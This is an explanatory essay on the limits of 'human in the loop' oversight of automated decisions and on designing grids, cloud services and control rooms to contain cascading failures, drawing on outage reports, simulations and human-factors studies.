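Companies often answer worries about AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase is misleading for most deployed decision systems because they have no loop.

In machines like those in Sheridan's early work on supervisory control, the result of each instruction shows up in the next sensor readings. This is different from a process in which an AI system scores loan applications and an employee approves each result. The information comes from many sources, and the decision does not normally return to any of them, so the employee is one step in a one-way process.

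The phrase "in the loop" also has an everyday meaning, which is that someone receives information and normally does nothing with it. Wilson and colleagues think the two meanings blur, so that a person who merely sees the decisions seems to control them. This can also bring a legal advantage, because some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a token human reviewer may be enough to prevent those rights from applying.

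A review of more than a hundred studies found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains.

A lender can adjust its scoring based on which borrowers repay, but it finds this out only months later and never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. This feedback also usually doesn't reach the employee who approved the decision, so she can't use it to improve.

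Waymo's remote assistants are in a real loop by this standard. The car sends a request, a person answers, the car moves, and its sensors measure what happens next. The objection to the metaphor does not apply to them, but the more practical questions that Wilson and colleagues recommend do. These are what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. On 20 December, the assistants' answers often took effect too late.

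An engineer who approves AI-written security patches may be worse off. If she approves 200 in a day and spends two minutes on each, the reviews alone take more than six and a half hours. If one of the patches slows a database at another company, the engineers there will see the fault but not the patch that caused it, and she won't see the fault at all.

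## Designing systems that spread less trouble and show more of it

The engineer who approves 200 patches a day would need less foresight if a bad patch could slow only one company's database, and she would learn faster if she could see the slowdown. Designers can help by limiting how much one part of a system disturbs the others and by improving what operators see and practise. Records of real outages support a few of these remedies, but most have improved results only in simulations or experiments.

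### Wider margins and longer delays

Wider margins are the simplest remedy, but they cost money every day because equipment stands partly idle. Albustami and Taha tested how much they help in a simulated grid with 2,000 buses, the points where lines and equipment meet. They adjusted one region to resemble Spain just before the blackout, then reduced the output of its renewable plants, which raised the voltage. The margin in the table is how far the voltage is from the level at which a relay disconnects the most exposed plant, as a share of nominal voltage.

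| Margin | First plant disconnects after | Plants lost before the region separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 seconds | 16 |
| 2% | 23 seconds | 14 |
| 3% | 42 seconds | 4 |
| 4% | 80 seconds | 1 |

The region fell out of step with the rest of the grid in every case. With the widest margin, a growing oscillation separated it after only one plant had disconnected. The extra margin delayed the separation by about a minute, long enough for an operator to switch a reactor by hand if someone has already decided to do so.

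A longer delay before a relay acts can also help, because it gives the faster voltage controls time to bring the voltage down. The two interacting loops then run at different speeds, as when one of the two office thermostats is slowed. In a model of the British grid, raising the delay from 0.05 to 0.2 seconds cut one cascade from 17 plants to 6, but it made little difference in two smaller test grids. A longer delay also means that equipment has to withstand high voltage for longer. Separating speeds is routine inside a single plant, but this evidence that it can limit cascades between plants comes only from simulations.

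### Isolation, and when it backfires

Isolation divides a system into units with few links between them, so that trouble in one stays there. Google Cloud has separate regions for this purpose. On 20 August 2026, planned work on optical fibre unexpectedly reduced the network capacity between data centres in its Oregon region. Automatic rerouting failed to move the traffic to spare capacity, and delays and retries spread the trouble to storage, databases and many other services. According to Google Cloud (2026), the disruption lasted two hours and 22 minutes, but services in other regions kept working normally. We can't tell from one outage how often isolation between regions would work this well.

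A boundary between parts of a system contains a problem only if the problem has to cross it slowly. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) discusses a Google outage that reached every region on 12 June 2025. Google had installed new code one region at a time so that a defect would show up early. But the defective part ran only when a certain kind of policy data arrived, and none did during the installation. When such data arrived on 12 June, Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and the code crashed. Google now wants to spread such data gradually. Hochstein wonders whether this will cause a different outage in a few years, when two regions hold inconsistent data.

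Load can cross a boundary too. During the Oregon outage, engineers moved work away from the damaged network, which is safe only if the destination has enough spare capacity. If two equally sized regions each run at 60% of capacity and one takes over all the other's work, its load rises to 120% of its capacity.

In a power grid, isolating a unit can also deprive its neighbours of support, as happened in Spain when disconnected plants stopped absorbing reactive power. Albustami and Taha measured this effect by changing one thing at a time in three test grids. The table shows how many further plants disconnected within a second of one severe event.

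| Change | 39-bus grid | 140-bus grid | British grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| A reactor replaces the absorption of each lost plant | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plants adjust their reactive power to control voltage | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the simulations, replacing the lost support prevented nearly three-quarters or more of the disconnections, so its loss caused most of them. Installing a reactor at every plant would be expensive, whereas letting the plants control voltage worked slightly better and uses equipment that many already have. Spain has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, so its grid may eventually provide a real test.

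### Limits on retries

Retries can spread trouble even when each program follows good advice. If a service fails half of its requests and callers retry up to three times, each request leads to an average of 1.875 attempts (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125). If this happens at each of three services in a chain, the effects multiply, and the last service can receive up to 1.875³ (about 6.6) times its normal load.

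Random delays spread retries out. If 1,000 clients lose a connection together and all retry after exactly ten seconds, the service gets 1,000 requests at once. If each client instead waits a random time between 5 and 15 seconds, the service gets about 100 requests a second.

A retry budget limits retries to a share of normal traffic. In the earlier example of a metastable failure, where retries doubled a load of 700 requests per second, a budget of 20% would have held the total to 840. That is below the restored capacity of 1,000, so the service would have recovered.

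Programmers often leave these limits out. In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) searched 200 open-source projects and found 113 retry settings, only one of which randomised the delay. Nearly a third of the settings retried immediately. They came from 23 projects, all written mainly in Python, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

They also simulated five services in a chain, each running at half its capacity. When three of the services failed 60% of their requests, the results were:

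- 55.4% of requests succeeded with no retries;
- 41.5% succeeded with up to three retries, even though these had increasing, randomised delays;
- 54.9% succeeded with a retry budget that shrank as failures increased.

Random delays didn't save the standard policy, because they don't reduce the number of retries. The budget did save it, but the result was still slightly worse than no retries in all three scenarios tested. The simulation therefore shows that a budget limits the harm, but it doesn't show the benefit of retrying after a brief fault, which is the reason to retry.

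During Google's outage of June 2025, the crashed software restarted in the larger regions without random delays, so many copies contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. Recovery in one region took up to about two hours and 40 minutes while engineers slowed the restarts, according to a copy of Google's report on the status page of Ventrata, a software company. Hochstein points out that such behaviour is hard to test beforehand, because a system works differently during recovery. The case shows that leaving out random delays can prolong an outage, but nobody can count the outages that such delays have prevented.

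Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer their remedy of serving original requests first, because longer delays between retries also removed the failure but made users wait. More generally, they suggest that actions that disturb other components should wait until the whole system has settled. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which combinations of queue size, request rate and retry policy make such failures possible, so that designers could avoid them.

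### Settings that neighbours agree on

In Virginia, a reclosing scheme and a dip counter that were each reasonable on their own combined to remove 1,260 megawatts of load. The obvious remedy is for owners to compare protection settings before connecting their equipment. But each owner then has to reveal details that may be commercially sensitive, and perhaps accept a little more risk to its own equipment to keep its neighbours supplied.

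Ledinot (2021), in *CPS Engineering*, sees a particular danger when physical control loops span systems that different owners develop and manage independently, because nobody has enough authority to make the parts fit together. Accident investigations support this view, but they mostly show what happened without an agreement between owners. There is little evidence that agreements reduce real cascades. Virginia lost more than twice as much load in July 2026 as in July 2024, so publishing the lesson from the first event was not enough to prevent another.

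### Finding bad interactions on paper

Owners can compare settings only if they know which ones interact. Older hazard analysis methods mostly start from component failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, analysts consider how each component could fail and what would follow. Ledinot argues that in heavily connected systems, overlooked interactions are now as serious a concern as failed components.

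Nancy Leveson's method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts from the control loops instead. The waterworks is a small enough example to show the steps. One controller sets the pumps to keep the tank full. The other runs the filters that supply the basin and takes them out of service for cleaning.

1. *Losses* are the outcomes that people want to avoid. Here, the town runs out of water.
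2. *Hazards* are states of the system that could lead to a loss. The basin could fall to the level where the pumps trip, or the tank could run empty.
3. *Unsafe control actions* are commands that create a hazard. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give each command, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long. The tank controller might run the pumps faster than the filters can supply for too long. The filter controller might start cleaning a filter when the pumps need all of them.
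4. *Causal scenarios* explain why a controller would do this. The tank controller measures only the tank, so it has no information about the basin. The filter controller follows a cleaning timetable and has no information about demand.
5. *Constraints* are rules that prevent it. Once the basin is below 1.2 metres, the pumps must not exceed the filters' output. Cleaning must not start unless the remaining filters can supply the pumps.

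Everything in this analysis works as designed, so someone listing broken parts could easily miss the problem. The constraints need checking too. If the basin hovers around 1.2 metres, the pumps might keep switching between two speeds, so the limit should stay in force until the basin has risen to, say, 1.5 metres. Slowing the pumps also lets the tank level fall, so somebody must decide in advance which districts lose water first.

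Comparisons of STPA with older methods give mixed results. In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. The students found more software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners took longer to use it. In a 2019 paper, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results from both.

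Leveson and John Thomas describe a more demanding test in their 2018 handbook. EPRI had experts apply several methods to a nuclear plant design without telling them about a real event that had occurred there. According to the handbook, only the experts using STPA found it. Leveson invented STPA, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

All these studies compare what analysts wrote down, and none measures whether the systems later had fewer accidents. STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't rank scenarios by likelihood. It can reveal an interaction only if the diagram includes both controllers, which is hardest to ensure when the second one belongs to another company.

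### Checking the next switching action

Albustami and Taha designed a screening method to tell operators whether it is safe to disconnect a particular reactor at a particular time, which a paper analysis can't do. Before each action or possible failure, the method calculates whether the voltage would cross any protective relay's setting before the voltage controls could respond.

The method divides the expected voltage rise at each plant's relay by that relay's margin. If the result is 1 or more, the method counts the plant as disconnected, adds the further rise this causes, and repeats the calculation until no more plants are at risk. Suppose an operator wants to disconnect a reactor near three plants. The table gives invented figures for the total rise at each relay.

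| Plant | Margin | After disconnecting the reactor | After losing A | After losing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 kV | 2.2 kV, disconnects | | |
| B | 3 kV | 1.5 kV | 3.3 kV, disconnects | |
| C | 6 kV | 1.8 kV | 3.0 kV | 5.0 kV, stays connected |

A check of only the first effect would predict the loss of one plant, but the action would cause the loss of two. If the method detects a danger, it also searches for the cheapest fast correction, such as having other plants absorb more reactive power.

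Albustami and Taha tested the method on 185 events in four benchmark grids, then simulated each event in detail. In the simulations, 55 events caused at least one further plant to disconnect within a second. The method had flagged all 55, along with five harmless ones. It had classified 122 events as safe, and none of these caused a further disconnection.

It was much less accurate about how far a cascade would spread. Of the 636 disconnections it predicted, 264 did not happen, nearly all of them in later stages. This error is tolerable in a warning system, since an operator mainly needs to know whether a cascade would start.

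The method found a fast correction for 34 of the 60 events that threatened at least one relay. Each correction prevented disconnections for the one second it was designed to cover, but in six cases plants disconnected afterwards. Planning for two seconds fixed those six but required more reactive power. Most of the remaining events had no fast remedy because the voltage jumped too far before any control could act. In those cases, an operator could only avoid switching or lower the voltage before switching.

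In the 2,000-bus grid that resembled Spain, the method examined 74 events in under four minutes. It flagged the reduction in renewable output that later caused the simulated collapse, along with 45 of the other 73 events. The flagged events included all 33 that proved dangerous in the detailed simulations. Operators can see clearly from this result that the grid is fragile, but it is less helpful for deciding which events to worry about first, because more than half were flagged.

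The method might not have flagged any single step that Spain's operators took. In the benchmarks, connecting a line or reducing exports never caused a further disconnection by itself. The operators took many such steps in succession, so displaying the margin left after each step might have helped more than warning them about the next one.

The main drawback is the data the method needs. It could certify 110 of the 185 benchmark events as safe with accurate voltage readings from inside the plants, but none with readings from the transmission grid alone. Grid operators would therefore need relay settings and live measurements from hundreds of companies. During the investigation in Spain, even the expert panel had trouble getting data from some companies.

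All these tests compare one calculation with another based on the same grid models. If a model is wrong about how a plant responds, both calculations can contain the same error. Albustami and Taha say the method still needs to be compared with field measurements, so it has only been shown to work in simulations.

### Displays that show a shared margin

The waterworks operator also needs to see a problem that develops without any switching. Her tank stays at its setpoint for 80 minutes while the basin drains. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, calls for displays that show the physical laws and limits governing a process. The operator can then see when a balance is wrong, even if no designer foresaw the cause.

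For the waterworks, such a display could show the tank and the basin as a single store. Together they hold 600 usable cubic metres, 400 in the tank and 200 in the basin, and the total falls by 150 an hour, so the water will last four hours. The operator could see this within minutes of the burst. She could also see that faster pumping only moves water from the basin to the tank.

Vicente's 2002 review found that ecological displays improved performance on tasks that required problem solving, but nobody had yet tested them with professionals in a full-scale simulator. Catherine Burns and colleagues did so in 2008 with licensed nuclear operators. The displays improved situational awareness when the operators had no procedure for the event, mostly while they were still detecting the problem. The researchers found no other strong effects.

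That result is relevant to cascades because they often start in ways that no procedure covers. But the experiment measured what operators knew rather than whether they saved the plant, and no one has yet shown that such displays reduce cascades in real control rooms. Designers also have to understand the physics of the whole system before they can build such a display. If the basin belongs to another company, they need that company's permission to show the level.

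A display can also show what the automation is about to do. At the waterworks, a line reading "pumps will trip in 48 minutes" would spare the operator the calculation. The display should also list the assumptions behind that estimate, because the pumps would trip sooner if another filter clogged. A countdown to a single trip resembles the component displays that helped in Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, which suggests it would help too, but this is an inference from simulator results.

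### Preparing people for bad days

Displays and warnings can fail too, so operators need ways to cope without them. In *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, Edwards and Lee report interviews they did for NASA with 12 retired air traffic controllers in California about how they had coped with such failures.

Most of the controllers' strategies created more time or more space. If a radio or radar failed, they first made sure all aircraft were safely separated, then tried to move them out of the affected airspace. They increased the distance between aircraft, went back to basic methods, and looked for a neighbouring sector or centre that could take over. In a thunderstorm, they preferred to separate aircraft by altitude, because this needs little monitoring. Stopping departures was a last resort.

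Neighbours can take over only if they have spare capacity. Edwards and Lee therefore warn against designing future airspace to run at full capacity on a normal day. A buffer that looks wasteful in good weather may later let a controller try a second plan.

The controllers also described tools that still worked but no longer helped. During a thunderstorm, for example, a controller might stop sending routes by data link because speaking to the pilot is faster. Edwards and Lee call this "functional failure". The tool gives no warning because nothing has broken. But if managers set traffic levels assuming the tool saves work, the controller suddenly has too many aircraft.

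The controllers had learned most of these strategies on the job. Some had refresher training before the rainy season, or a morning briefing on the day's likely problems. Newer controllers would have fewer strategies, so Edwards and Lee suggest teaching the strategies directly. They relied on the memories of volunteers from one state and did not measure how well each strategy worked.

Operators can learn to handle faulty tools by practising with them. A waterworks exercise could freeze the basin reading at 3 metres while the true level fell, much as FirstEnergy's alarm list stopped updating in 2003. The trainer would see whether anyone checked the level another way, and whether the two operators spoke before the pumps tripped. The exercise would take both operators away from normal work and require a simulator that includes both parts of the plant.

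Joint exercises let organisations practise working together. In GridEx, which NERC has run every two years since 2011, utilities and government agencies respond to simulated attacks on the grid. Participants learn whom to call and which telephone numbers are out of date. But participation is voluntary and large blackouts are rare, so it is hard to tell whether the practice helps people handle a real one.

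The evidence for team training in general is stronger. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that team training moderately improved teams' performance. They pooled many kinds of training, so their result doesn't show how well a utility and a data centre would coordinate after one joint exercise. To find that out, researchers could give half of a group of neighbouring control rooms a joint exercise and the other half the same hours of separate practice, then test them all in an unfamiliar simulated cascade several months later.
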